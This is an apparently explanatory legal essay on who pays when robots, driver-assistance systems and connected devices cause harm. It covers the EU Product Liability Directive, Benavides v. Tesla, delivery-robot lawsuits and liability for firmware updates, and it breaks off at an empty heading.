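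Each authorised vehicle must also have an *authorised self-driving entity*, which has general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle can still drive itself safely and legally. The entity must be of good repute and financial standing, and be listed in a public register. For journeys with no user-in-charge, the government can license operators who must detect and deal with problems on the way. As the machine takes over more of the driving, duties shift from the person inside to named companies.

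The immunity covers only offences. Civil claims for damages fall under a separate 2018 Act, which requires the insurer of a self-driving vehicle to pay the victim first and lets the insurer recover the money from whoever was at fault.

Most of the 2024 Act is not yet in force. The rules on permits for automated passenger services took effect in May 2026, but as Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) explains, much of the rest depends on further regulations. No one can be a user-in-charge yet, because the government cannot authorise any vehicle under the Act until both Houses of Parliament approve a statement of safety principles. A consultation on the draft statement ran until September. The government's *Automated Vehicles Act Implementation Programme* gives 2027 as the target for implementation.

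Nothing similar exists for household robots. No register lists a company as responsible for the robot's conduct, so the visitor's lawyers would have to find out who wrote the firmware and who could have stopped the robot.

### The European Parliament's proposal of 2020

In October 2020 the European Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to propose strict liability for the *operators* of high-risk AI systems. Parliament's draft covered two kinds of operator, since two parties may be in control. A *front-end operator* has some control over the risk and also benefits from the system's operation. A *back-end operator* continuously defines the system's features and supplies data and essential support. A robot's owner could be the front-end operator and its manufacturer the back-end operator, and a victim could have claimed the whole loss from either.

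The draft would have imposed strict liability only for systems on a high-risk list, with liability capped at €2 million for death or injury and insurance compulsory. For other systems, it presumed that the operator was at fault. Operators could rebut this by showing that they had chosen a suitable system, put it into operation properly, monitored it and installed available updates. An owner who kept good records would therefore have faced little risk of liability for a robot that was not on the list.

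The Parliament's resolution did not bind the Commission. In 2022 the Commission proposed a milder AI Liability Directive, which would have kept fault-based liability and mainly made it easier for claimants to obtain evidence and prove a causal link. It announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and later did so. The new Product Liability Directive, which the EU did adopt, is aimed at manufacturers and other businesses that supply products, so national law still mostly determines what a private owner owes.

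### Delivery robots

When one company makes, owns and operates the device, a victim doesn't have to choose between suing the maker, the owner and the operator. Starship Technologies, which runs delivery robots, is in this position in an Arizona lawsuit. According to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Robot delivery gone wrong* (2026), Trudy Perez was a 73-year-old parking attendant at Arizona State University in September 2023 when a robot crossed in front of her. As she walked behind it, it allegedly reversed and knocked her down. Her lawyers say she fractured her spine, according to KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026). She is suing for strict product liability and negligence. The complaint also names an unidentified remote operator, who it alleges either failed to intervene or steered the robot into her.

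Under the Arizona Legislature's *28-1223. Operator*, only a business may operate such a robot, and it must have a human agent who can monitor or physically control it. A customer does not become the operator by ordering a meal. The business counts as the operator, but "solely for the purpose of assessing compliance with applicable traffic laws". The section therefore helps Perez argue that Starship failed to give way to a pedestrian, which Counsel Stack's *Arizona § 28-1224* lists among a robot's obligations, but it doesn't by itself entitle her to damages.

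Starship denies that it should pay, attributing her injuries to her own negligence, earlier injuries and a third party (Carey, 2026, *Can You Believe It?*). The robot company Avride also denied the allegations in a suit by a cyclist in Austin, Texas, and blamed the cyclist, KUSJ-FM reports. A single defendant makes it clear who should answer the claim, but both companies still dispute that they owe anything. Single defendants may also become less common as more robots work for delivery platforms. A New Jersey cyclist, for example, plans to sue both Uber and an autonomous vehicle company (Cortright, 2026, *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company*).

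On 26 October 2026, a Starship robot delivering for the platform Bolt in Tallinn, Estonia, entered a crossing on a red light, and a bus braked hard and hit it. As many as nine people were hurt, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*. Starship said that night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the position of the signals had led the robot to misread the light, and the company routed its robots away from the junction. A private owner could hardly have found the cause or rerouted every robot in the city.

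### What the household robot's owner owes

If, as before, the owner had the robot serviced, accepted the update and noticed nothing wrong, the owner probably owes the visitor nothing under English law. Reasonable people buy robots from reputable manufacturers and trust the firmware, and two uneventful days gave the owner no reason to stop trusting it. The result would probably be the same under German law.

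In France the owner is presumed liable for the whole €90,000, because the robot belonged to the owner and was moving when it struck the visitor. To rebut this, the owner would have to show that the manufacturer was the real keeper. If that fails, the owner, or more often the owner's home insurer, pays the visitor and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. This is hard on an owner who did nothing wrong, but it means the injured visitor doesn't have to investigate the firmware before receiving any money.

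If the owner had seen the robot lurch at the top of the stairs the day before and still sent it up with the laundry, the owner would probably be liable in all three countries. The owner could have switched it off and gone without its housework for a day. The manufacturer may be liable as well, but its mistake would not excuse the owner's.

A different contract could also change the answer. Suppose the household had rented the robot from a manufacturer whose staff monitored it remotely and could stop it at any time. An English court would find it harder to fault the household for not supervising the robot. In France, the household would have a better argument that the manufacturer had kept direction and control.

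## The manufacturer's liability for a defective device

When a careful owner owes nothing, the visitor's next claim is against the manufacturer. In the European Union and England, the visitor has to show that the robot was defective, but not that the manufacturer was careless. American courts also use the word "defective", but in disputes about a product's design they often ask whether the manufacturer made a reasonable choice, which is close to asking whether it was careless.

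### What a claimant has to prove in the European Union

The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union adopted the Product Liability Directive in 2024. Under it, a claimant has to prove that the device was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage.

Whether the new rules or the 1985 ones apply depends on the day someone first supplies the individual robot in the EU, even if only to a shop. A robot that arrived at a shop in November 2026 normally falls under the 1985 directive, even if its owner didn't receive it until Christmas. An identical robot first supplied in the EU in mid-December falls under the new directive.

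A *product* is any movable thing, and the new definition settles a long argument by including software, whether it runs on the device or on a distant server. Information is not a product, so someone who follows bad advice in an e-book has no claim under these rules. A chatbot that gives the same advice is harder to classify, because AI systems count as software but their answers look like information. The directive also excludes free open-source software that its developers supply outside any commercial activity. If a robot maker builds such software into its robots, the robot maker is liable for defects in it, not the volunteers who wrote it.

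The manufacturer is liable only for a fixed list of *damage*: death and personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that the victim doesn't use for work. The visitor could recover medical costs and lost earnings in full, and compensation for pain as far as national law allows it. The list excludes the defective product itself, so if the robot also falls down the stairs and breaks, the owner has to claim the €12,000 under the contract of sale. It also excludes purely financial loss, such as the neighbour's €4,000. A company cannot claim for its own losses, though an insurer that has paid the victim can take over the victim's claim. Neither the manufacturer's terms of use nor national law can cap what an injured person recovers for listed damage.

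Many household robots come from outside the EU, and suing a foreign manufacturer can be slow and expensive. The directive therefore lets the visitor sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. If there is neither, the visitor can sue the company that stored and dispatched the robot. The shop is liable only if the visitor asks who supplied the robot and the shop fails to name a suitable company within a month.

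### How safe a robot has to be

In deciding whether the robot lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, courts consider what the public at large may expect, not what this visitor expected. They take account of the product's design, its instructions and its reasonably foreseeable use, which includes some misuse. The directive's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at its start, give the examples of machine operators losing concentration and of children's behaviour. A manufacturer cannot make a dangerous robot safe in law by listing everything that might go wrong with it. But a robot doesn't become defective just because a better one goes on sale.

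It is less clear how courts should treat a product that is safe on average. If the robots meet the standard of one serious injury a year for every 10,000 in use, the manufacturer will say that people are entitled to expect a low accident rate and that this one is low. The visitor will say that nobody expects a laundry robot to knock a guest down the stairs, however rarely it happens.

English cases under the 1985 rules give some support to each side. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. Doctors knew that a small proportion of donated blood carried the virus, but for part of the period they could not tell which. The High Court held that the infected blood was defective because the public expected clean blood, and it refused to consider whether the authority could have avoided the infections. In later cases about artificial hips, English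 judges were more willing to weigh a product's benefits and the difficulty of making it safer. Every artificial hip wears a little, whereas the robot did something outside its job, so the visitor probably still has the better argument.

According to the recitals, a court should be able to treat a product as defective if it belongs to the same production series as one already proved defective. One finding of defect could therefore help every claimant whose robot runs the same software.

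### Learned behaviour and undiscoverable defects

Under recital 32 of the directive, manufacturers should be liable for harmful "unexpected behaviour" if they designed a product that was able to develop it, because people may expect software whose design prevents hazardous behaviour. For liability, this is the opposite of Matthias's view that nobody is responsible for what a learning machine does, because nobody could predict it. The maker of his galloping robot dog could be liable without having foreseen the galloping, because it should have made sure that the dog could not run into a child at speed, whatever it learned.

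Recitals guide judges but are not rules in their own right. The corresponding rule, in Article 7, is milder and only requires courts to consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects it. Under Article 11(1)(e), a manufacturer escapes liability by proving that the defect could not have been discovered, given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge when the product reached the market or while it was within the manufacturer's control.

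This is hard to prove. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a company is not excused because it, or even its whole industry, did not know. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted the 1985 directive in much the same way in a 1997 case against the United Kingdom. Its Advocate General, who advises the judges, illustrated the limits of accessibility with research that an academic in Manchuria publishes only in Chinese, in a local journal, which a European manufacturer could hardly be expected to have read.

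How much the defence protects makers of learning machines depends on how a court describes the defect. Suppose the robot learned, weeks after it was sold, to save time by cutting the corner at the top of the stairs. A court could describe the defect as the habit of cutting that corner, which perhaps no test could have revealed in advance. Or it could describe the defect as a design that lets the robot learn dangerous movements near people, a danger engineers have known about for decades. The judge in the blood case preferred the more general description. The authority knew some bags carried the virus, so it could not rely on the defence merely because it didn't know which ones.

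The general description seems better for robots too. A company that sells a machine able to improvise knows the machine will sometimes improvise badly, and can include the cost of compensation in the price. The defence would still protect a manufacturer from liability for a kind of danger that nobody had suspected and that neither the manufacturer nor an insurer could have priced.

Governments may also keep existing national exceptions to the defence, or create new ones for specific types of product if the public interest justifies them. A country could therefore abolish the defence for household robots but keep it for other products.

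### The state of national law

The EU directive takes effect through national laws, which governments have until 9 December 2026 to pass. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, reported on 19 June that Hungary had adopted its law and that Croatia, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Slovakia and Sweden had published bills. It did not list France, where the robot's owner faces the greatest risk, in either group.

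Finland's bill, like its existing law, omits the defence for undiscoverable defects. Hungary and the other eight countries chose to keep the defence, some with exceptions for particular sectors. If the robot's flaw was undiscoverable, a visitor in Helsinki could recover the €90,000 from the manufacturer, but one in Copenhagen might recover nothing.

If a government misses the deadline, the visitor cannot sue the manufacturer under the directive, because directives do not directly bind private companies. But national courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can. The visitor may also have a claim against the government for a loss caused by the delay.

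England is outside the EU and still applies the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which Parliament based on the 1985 directive. The Act clearly covers a robot, though probably not software sold on its own. So the visitor who fell in Manchester, who could recover nothing from a careful owner, can still claim from the manufacturer without proving negligence.

### Three kinds of defect in American law

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law. Many courts follow the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary by the American Law Institute, which divides defects into three kinds. A product has a *manufacturing defect* if it departs from its intended design, like a robot that leaves the factory with a loose wheel. The manufacturer is liable for such a defect even if it took all possible care. A product has a *design defect* if a reasonable alternative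 design would have reduced its foreseeable risks and the product is not reasonably safe without it. A product has a *warning defect* if reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced those risks and the product is not reasonably safe without them. Some states add or substitute a test of whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.

A design defect claim would be argued much like a negligence case. To prove the defect, the visitor's engineers would have to propose a better robot. Suppose they suggest adding a €30 sensor, lasting five years, that stops the robot when someone is near the stairs. On the earlier figures, each robot causes an average of €9 of serious injury a year. The sensor costs €6 a year, so it is worth fitting if it prevents more than two thirds of that harm. The manufacturer might reply that a robot with this sensor would keep stopping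 and block the landing.

Software errors don't fit neatly into these categories. An error in the code is present in every robot that runs it, which makes the error look like a design defect. But if the code fails to do what its programmers intended, the error also looks like a manufacturing defect, for which liability is stricter. When a robot learned the behaviour from data, the programmers may have had no detailed intention to compare it with.

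### Whether software is a product in the United States

The *Restatement* defines a product mainly as a tangible object, but includes other things when people distribute and use them similarly. This definition matters a great deal for a software agent or a chatbot, but seldom for the software inside a robot, because the robot is tangible. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a mother sued over a risk-assessment tool that New Jersey courts used to help decide whom to release before trial. She alleged that a man released with its help had murdered her son. A federal appeals court held that the tool was not a product.

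In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to its chatbots, killed himself. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed her product liability claims to proceed where they concerned the app's design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not where they concerned ideas expressed in the conversations. EU product liability law similarly excludes information. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective.

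Even where software counts as a product, Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, thinks courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on the makers of AI. American courts usually require that a manufacturer could have foreseen the general kind of harm, even when liability is strict. His *Is the Law Ready for Driverless Cars?* (2018) gives the example of a hybrid car that learns to drive more efficiently. The car performs best when it starts the day with a full battery, so it learns to run its petrol engine in the garage overnight, and the fumes kill the family. The car's engineers would have expected crashes, but not deaths from exhaust fumes.

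David Vladeck argues for strict liability in *Machines Without Principals* (2014). When a driverless car crashes and nobody can explain why, he would make the manufacturer pay without any finding of fault. He reasons that the victim is blameless, the manufacturer can spread the cost among its customers, and nobody has to fund an expensive search for an error that may be impossible to find. Gabriel Weil goes further in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), arguing that courts should treat the development of some advanced AI systems as an abnormally dangerous activity. Companies that use explosives are already liable on that basis, whether or not anything was defective.

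Calo may well be right about what judges will do, since they have been moving towards reasonableness in design cases for decades. But his example is unusual, because most AI-controlled devices will hurt people in familiar ways. A fall down the stairs, for instance, is one of the first dangers the maker of a household robot would consider.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

In August 2025, the first federal jury to reach a verdict on a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot found Tesla liable and awarded $243 million against it. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that steers within a lane and adjusts the car's speed while the driver remains in charge. Tesla had won two jury trials over the system in California in 2023.

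The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) describes the crash. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving his Model S along Card Sound Road in Key Largo, an undivided rural road with little lighting. Autopilot was on and limited the car to 45 miles an hour. McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62, which overrode Autopilot's speed control but not its steering. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car's sensors detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but the car did not sound an alert or brake. It drove through the junction and hit the Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend Dillon Angulo was seriously injured.

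McGee told the emergency operator that he hadn't been looking. He accepted that watching for stop signs was his job, but also testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. In three months of owning the car, he had been locked out of Autopilot 23 times for inattention. He would often pull over, put the car in Park, shift back into Drive and turn Autopilot on again.

Benavides's estate and Angulo brought four claims, and two of them, defective design and failure to warn, reached the jury, according to Midpage's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2025). The table lists the plaintiffs' main arguments alongside the answers Tesla (2025) gave when it asked the trial judge to overturn the verdict.

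| What was missing | The claimants' argument | Tesla's answer |
|---|---|---|
| A limit on where Autopilot works, known as geofencing | The owner's manual restricted automatic steering to highways and limited-access roads, but the car allowed it on Card Sound Road | Of the many 2019 cars with driver assistance, only a hands-free Cadillac had such a limit |
| A camera to check that the driver is watching the road | Sensing hands on the wheel did not keep drivers attentive, as McGee's lock-outs showed | Only four cars had such cameras, and McGee was holding the wheel |
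| Automatic braking for hazards outside the lane | The car detected the Tahoe and did nothing | No 2019 car could have prevented this crash, and such braking would cause dangerous false alarms |
| Better warnings | Tesla's warnings were inadequate for a system that drivers were likely to trust too much | The car and its manual told drivers to stay attentive, and the danger of not looking is obvious |

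Tesla's argument about braking is its most convincing. The data showing that the car had detected the Tahoe came from a program that collected information for future features and was not connected to the brakes. McGee was also pressing the accelerator, and expecting a 2019 car to brake despite that would be a demanding standard.

Tesla's answer about geofencing is weaker. It had already decided which roads the steering system was for, and the Cadillac shows that a carmaker could enforce such a decision. Most competitors didn't do so, which is evidence of what was reasonable but doesn't settle the matter. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Learned Hand's court held the owners of two tugboats liable for not carrying radios that would have warned of a storm, although few tugs carried them. Florida law requires juries to judge a design by the state of the art when the product was made, but it describes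 this as scientific and technical knowledge, which covers more than what most companies chose to sell.

It is harder to establish whether any of these features would have prevented the crash. Tesla argues that McGee alone caused it, because he would have stopped if he had looked up. The claimants' experts conceded that he might have reached for his phone in an ordinary car, and other drivers have run the same stop sign without Autopilot. The claimants answered that McGee took his eyes off the road because he trusted the car to cope. Federal safety investigators later found that Autopilot encouraged drivers to trust it without doing enough to keep them attentive. This gives some support to the claimants' general theory, but the finding came years after the crash and did not concern McGee, so it is weaker evidence of why he acted as he did that night.

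The jury put 33% of the responsibility on Tesla and the rest on McGee, who had already settled with the claimants. It valued the claimants' losses at about $129 million. Tesla's share was about $43 million, made up of $19.5 million for the estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in *punitive damages*, which punish the defendant but go to the claimants, unlike a fine. Insurance Journal reports that the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to set the verdict aside in February 2026. She found that the evidence more than supported the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments.

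### The appeal

Tesla has appealed to the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, and business groups have filed a brief in its support (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit*, 2026). They mainly object that the claimants argue this car needed geofencing, cameras and wider automatic braking because it had Autopilot, not that every car needs them. Under that argument, a carmaker could reduce its liability by offering no driver assistance at all, even if driver assistance saves lives. Carmakers have watched the case because, Fortune (2025) reports, they fear juries will blame them even when drivers act recklessly.

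The claimants argue that Autopilot was defective and that Tesla released it before it was safe. They can also answer the business groups by pointing out that a system that steers for minutes at a time gives drivers a reason to stop watching the road, which a car without it does not. If that effect is predictable, it seems fair to ask the company that creates it to counteract it. The business groups are right that requiring this makes some safety features more expensive to offer, so juries need to weigh the accidents a feature prevents as well as those it makes more likely.

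Tesla has a better chance of reducing the punitive damages. Florida allows them in product cases only for conduct that shows a disregard for life comparable to manslaughter. In *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), a Florida appeals court refused to allow a claim for punitive damages over another Autopilot crash, partly because the system met industry standards. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) also argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment.

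If the court allows punitive damages, it will have to decide which amount to use for Florida's cap of three times compensatory damages. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce multiplies Tesla's own share, $42.57 million, for a maximum of $127.71 million. Judge Bloom used the full $129 million, for a maximum of about $387 million, which leaves the award intact. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the verdict overturned or, failing that, the lower cap applied, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Electrek also reports that Judge Bloom sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for deliberate violations, after a researcher recovered crash data that the company had told the claimants did not exist.

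The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending, and the court does not appear to have decided it yet.

Under the EU's new product liability directive, McGee's inattention in the same crash would count as foreseeable use if a court thought it not unreasonable in the circumstances, and warnings alone could not make a defective car safe. If the claimants proved a defect that helped cause the crash, McGee's fault would not reduce what Tesla owed them. But the directive provides only for compensation, so they could not use it to claim the $200 million in punitive damages.

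### Settlements

In 2026 Tesla settled a lawsuit that would have tested its liability for a newer system, Full Self-Driving. Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026) reports that a Tesla using the software hit and killed Johna Story, 71, at high speed on an Arizona highway in 2023. She had left her car to direct traffic around an earlier crash caused by sun glare. Hers was the first known pedestrian death linked to Tesla's automation. Her daughter had sued Tesla and the driver, and the settlement terms are undisclosed.

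A trial could have examined whether a camera-based driving system is defective if glare can blind it without a timely warning to the driver. The federal road safety regulator is investigating that problem but cannot award damages to Story's family. *Benavides* leaves the question open because McGee had overridden part of the system and the jury was judging a 2019 design. Settlements spare families years of appeals but leave the next claimant to prove the defect from the beginning.

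### Bills on AI liability

Legislators have proposed both increasing and reducing manufacturers' liability. A Florida bill that would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems died in committee in March 2026, Electrek reports.

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products throughout the United States, which would settle the dispute in *Rodgers* and *Garcia*. Injured people could sue developers for defective design, inadequate warnings, broken express warranties and unreasonably dangerous products, as could state and federal attorneys general. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and has not become law. It will lapse if it is not enacted before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

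The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. One clause would make developers of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The AI LEAD Act would change little for the visitor, since a robot is already a product, but this clause could matter more if the robot ran on a frontier model. The visitor and the neighbour are both third parties, and nobody intended what the robot did to either of them.

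## When a firmware update, or the lack of one, causes the harm

The visitor fell two days after the robot received new firmware. If the robot was safe when it left the factory and the update made it dangerous, the manufacturer can argue that the defect did not exist when it sold the robot. Makers of ladders and kettles can seldom use that argument.

### Why the date of sale used to decide

Under the 1985 directive, a manufacturer escapes liability by showing that the defect probably wasn't there when it put the product into circulation. England's Consumer Protection Act 1987 contains much the same defence. This makes sense for a ladder, because once it has left the factory, the maker can't control whether it is dropped, left in the rain for years or badly repaired.

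The maker of a connected device can change it after the sale, and can make it worse. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update, which made its software try to read a 21st piece of data when only 20 were supplied. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and sued CrowdStrike in Georgia for losses it put at more than $500 million. Delta alleges that testing the update on a single computer would have revealed the error, and in May 2025 a judge allowed its claim for gross negligence to go ahead.

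If a robot maker did the same to 50,000 robots, the old defence would probably protect the maker from strict liability for a fault it had created, because every robot was sound when sold.

### The manufacturer's control

The new directive keeps the defence but withdraws it for defects that come from something within the *manufacturer's control*. Under Article 4(5), a manufacturer has control when it supplies a component or an update or modifies the product, or when it authorises or consents to someone else doing so. It also has control if it is able to send updates, even if it has never sent one.

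Under the recitals adopted by the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union, a robot maker consents to another company's software if it presents the software as part of its own product. The recitals give the example of a television that its maker presents as including a video app, although the buyer has to download the app from another company's website. If a defect in the app causes damage, the television maker is liable alongside the app's maker. A robot maker does not consent to another company's software just by making the connection technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to forbid them.

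Under Article 11(2), a manufacturer loses the defence if the defect is due to a connected service, software (including updates), the lack of an update needed to maintain safety, or a substantial modification of the product. The source of the defect must be within the manufacturer's control.

The manufacturer's control also affects how safe the robot has to be. Courts usually consider what people could expect when the product reached the market, but if the manufacturer kept control of it, they take account of when that control ended. A company that put a robot on the market in 2027 and can still update it in 2030 therefore can't rely entirely on 2027 standards.

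### Substantial modification and learning

Some changes are so large that the law treats the result as a new product. Where product safety rules say which changes count as *substantial*, the directive follows them. Otherwise, under Article 4(18), a change is substantial if it alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of an existing one or increases the risk. Firmware that let a laundry robot carry elderly people upstairs would probably qualify, but a patch that only closed a security hole would not.

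If someone outside the manufacturer's control makes such a change and then supplies the product commercially, Article 8(2) treats that person as its manufacturer. A company that bought used robots, installed its own firmware and resold them would be liable for falls the firmware caused. It could avoid liability for a defect in a part its work had not affected, such as an original wheel. Someone who only makes ordinary repairs does not become a manufacturer.

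Recital 40 applies the same principles to an AI system that continues to learn. If learning substantially modifies a robot, it counts as newly supplied at the time of the modification. That time may be hard to identify when the change is gradual, as when a robot cuts the corner at the top of the stairs a little more closely each week.

It would help the manufacturer very little to argue, as it might, that there was no substantial modification because its risk assessment had foreseen this kind of learning. The learning software is still within its control, which is enough to remove the later-defect defence, and the company could hardly claim that nobody could have discovered a danger it had foreseen.

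Substantial modification matters most for robots that reached the market just before the new rules apply, because the manufacturer can still use the old defence for them. Gibson Dunn's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns companies that a later "substantial modification or update" may bring such a product under the new directive. The recitals support this for substantial modifications, but give less support for ordinary updates, which under the recitals leave the original product's ten-year liability period unchanged. The visitor could also argue that the update is software and therefore a separate product supplied after 8 December 2026, but it is uncertain whether courts will accept this.

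If these arguments fail, the visitor can still sue whoever wrote the update for negligence. In England, which keeps the old defence, negligence may be the only claim against the manufacturer for a bad update. *The New EU Product Liability Reform* (Michot and Kristensen, 2026) reports that the Law Commission is consulting on reforms that cover similar issues.

### Five versions of the robot case

The table applies if the robot reached the EU market after 8 December 2026, the fault described caused the fall, and the visitor was not careless. In every version, the owner may also be liable in France as the robot's keeper.

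| What went wrong | Is the manufacturer liable under the directive? | Who else may owe the visitor money |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer sent a bad update | Yes | Nobody, if the owner was careful |
| A software firm sent a bad update with the manufacturer's authority | Yes | The software firm |
| The owner installed unofficial firmware | Probably not | The owner, and any company that sold the firmware |
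| The manufacturer never issued a necessary security patch | Yes | The intruder, if anyone can find them |
| The manufacturer issued the patch but the owner did not install it | Possibly not | The owner |

The simplest case is harm caused by the manufacturer's own update, because the manufacturer cannot defend itself by saying the robot was safe when sold. It could still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, but it would have to take account of tests that became available between the sale and the update.

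Suppose a specialist firm writes the navigation software and, with the manufacturer's authorisation, sends updates straight to the robots. Because it authorised the updates, the manufacturer is liable even if it never saw the code. The firm is also liable, as the maker of a defective component, and the visitor can claim the whole €90,000 from either. This seems fair, since the manufacturer chose the firm and the visitor had probably never heard of it.

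**An unofficial update.** If the owner instead installed firmware from an internet forum to make the robot faster, the manufacturer can use the later-defect defence, because the firmware was outside its control. The owner does not become a manufacturer under Article 8(2), which covers only commercial supply or use. But an English or German court could easily find it negligent to run untested firmware on a heavy machine near a staircase. In France, an owner who had replaced the manufacturer's software could hardly argue that the manufacturer still had direction and control of the robot.

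The visitor's one remaining argument against the manufacturer is that a safe robot would have rejected unofficial firmware, or had a speed limit near people that no firmware could remove. If a court agreed, the robot would have been defective from the day of sale, and the owner's conduct would not reduce what the manufacturer owed the visitor.

Suppose researchers publish a flaw that lets strangers steer the robot over the internet, the manufacturer does nothing for six months, and an intruder drives the robot into the visitor. The manufacturer can't avoid liability by arguing that the danger arose after the sale, and the intruder's part in the accident doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes. The recital on missing updates is mainly about cybersecurity, but Article 11(2) covers any update "necessary to maintain safety", so it should also cover new firmware that the robot needs to compensate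 for a camera that dims with age.

### A patch that the owner ignored

In the last version, the manufacturer fixes the flaw within a week and alerts every owner. The robot's owner dismisses the alert for two months, and then the intruder attacks.

Two passages of the directive seem to conflict. Under Recital 51, a manufacturer would not be liable for a missing update if installing it was beyond the manufacturer's control, as when the owner does not install it. But under Article 13(1), a manufacturer's liability is not reduced because a third party's act or omission also helped cause the damage, and in the visitor's claim the owner is a third party.

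The two passages are compatible if they apply at different stages. Recital 51 helps decide whether the manufacturer can use the later-defect defence and so owe nothing. Article 13(1) applies only to a manufacturer that is already liable. If the danger arose after the sale and the manufacturer did what it could, the defence succeeds and there is no liability for Article 13(1) to preserve. The visitor must then claim against the owner. Ignoring an urgent alert for two months would probably count as negligence in England and Germany, but a private owner may not have €90,000, and an insurer may refuse to pay if the policy excludes missed updates.

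The visitor's best reply is that the robot always had the flaw. Many security flaws are programming mistakes that nobody notices until years after the sale. If this flaw was such a mistake and made the robot defective when sold, the later-defect defence fails even though the owner ignored the patch. Article 13(1) then makes the manufacturer liable for the full sum. The manufacturer would answer that people are entitled to expect prompt patches but not code without mistakes. For an ordinary programming mistake, the visitor seems to have the better case, because the manufacturer made the mistake and the visitor never saw the alert.

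The visitor could also argue that installation was within the manufacturer's control. The manufacturer could have designed the robot to install urgent patches overnight, or to stay away from stairs until someone installed them. An alert buried in a menu would further weaken the manufacturer's position.

A court can reduce or refuse compensation if the person who ignored the patch is also the person who gets hurt. Article 13(2) allows this when the injured person was at fault, and recital 55 gives the example of someone who negligently fails to install an update. If the owner had fallen down the stairs and the court considered the owner half to blame, the manufacturer would owe €45,000 instead of €90,000. Article 13(2) also covers fault by someone for whom the injured person is responsible.

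Recital 55 also gives the visitor's claim some support, because it implies that a manufacturer can be liable to someone who neglected an update, though perhaps for less. It would be strange if the careless owner could recover half of their loss while an innocent visitor, hurt by the same flaw, recovered nothing.

### The duty to issue updates

The directive makes manufacturers pay for harm from missing updates, but it does not oblige them to issue any (recital 51). That duty comes from the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), a regulation that applies directly in every member state. It covers most hardware and software that connects to a network or another device, though cars and medical devices have their own rules.

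During a *support period*, the manufacturer must deal with security flaws without delay and provide free security updates. The period must reflect how long people are likely to use the product, and it must be at least five years unless that likely use is shorter. A robot that people reasonably expect to use for eight years therefore needs eight years of support. Before they pay, buyers must be able to see the month and year in which support ends. Where technically feasible, manufacturers must also supply security updates separately from new features, so that owners can get security fixes without accepting other changes to the robot.

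Consumer devices should normally install security updates automatically, but owners must be able to switch this off. Ignored patches should therefore become less common, and an owner who deliberately turns off automatic updates will find it harder to claim they were careful.

Most of these duties do not apply until 11 December 2027, the date most companies have been preparing for, according to Morrison & Foerster's *Old Products, New Obligations* (2026). But the reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, as the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) confirms, and they also cover products already on the market. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours. It must also inform the affected users.

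The main rules will apply to a household robot first supplied in December 2026 only if someone substantially modifies it after the rules take effect. For most such robots, the manufacturer must report an attack but has no duty under this law to issue a patch. A manufacturer that issues no patch may still have to compensate the people who get hurt.

The Cyber Resilience Act also covers only flaws that an attacker could exploit. If the robot misjudges the edge of a landing without anyone interfering, other product safety rules apply.

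A company that breaches the main duties can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The visitor gets none of this money, but a breach may help the visitor's claim. Michot and Kristensen point out that courts will presume a product defective if it does not comply with mandatory safety requirements, including those of the Cyber Resilience Act. The directive limits this presumption to requirements meant to protect against the kind of damage that occurred. It would apply if the robot was poorly protected against intruders and one took it over, but probably not if the box lacked a support date.

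### Volunteer firmware

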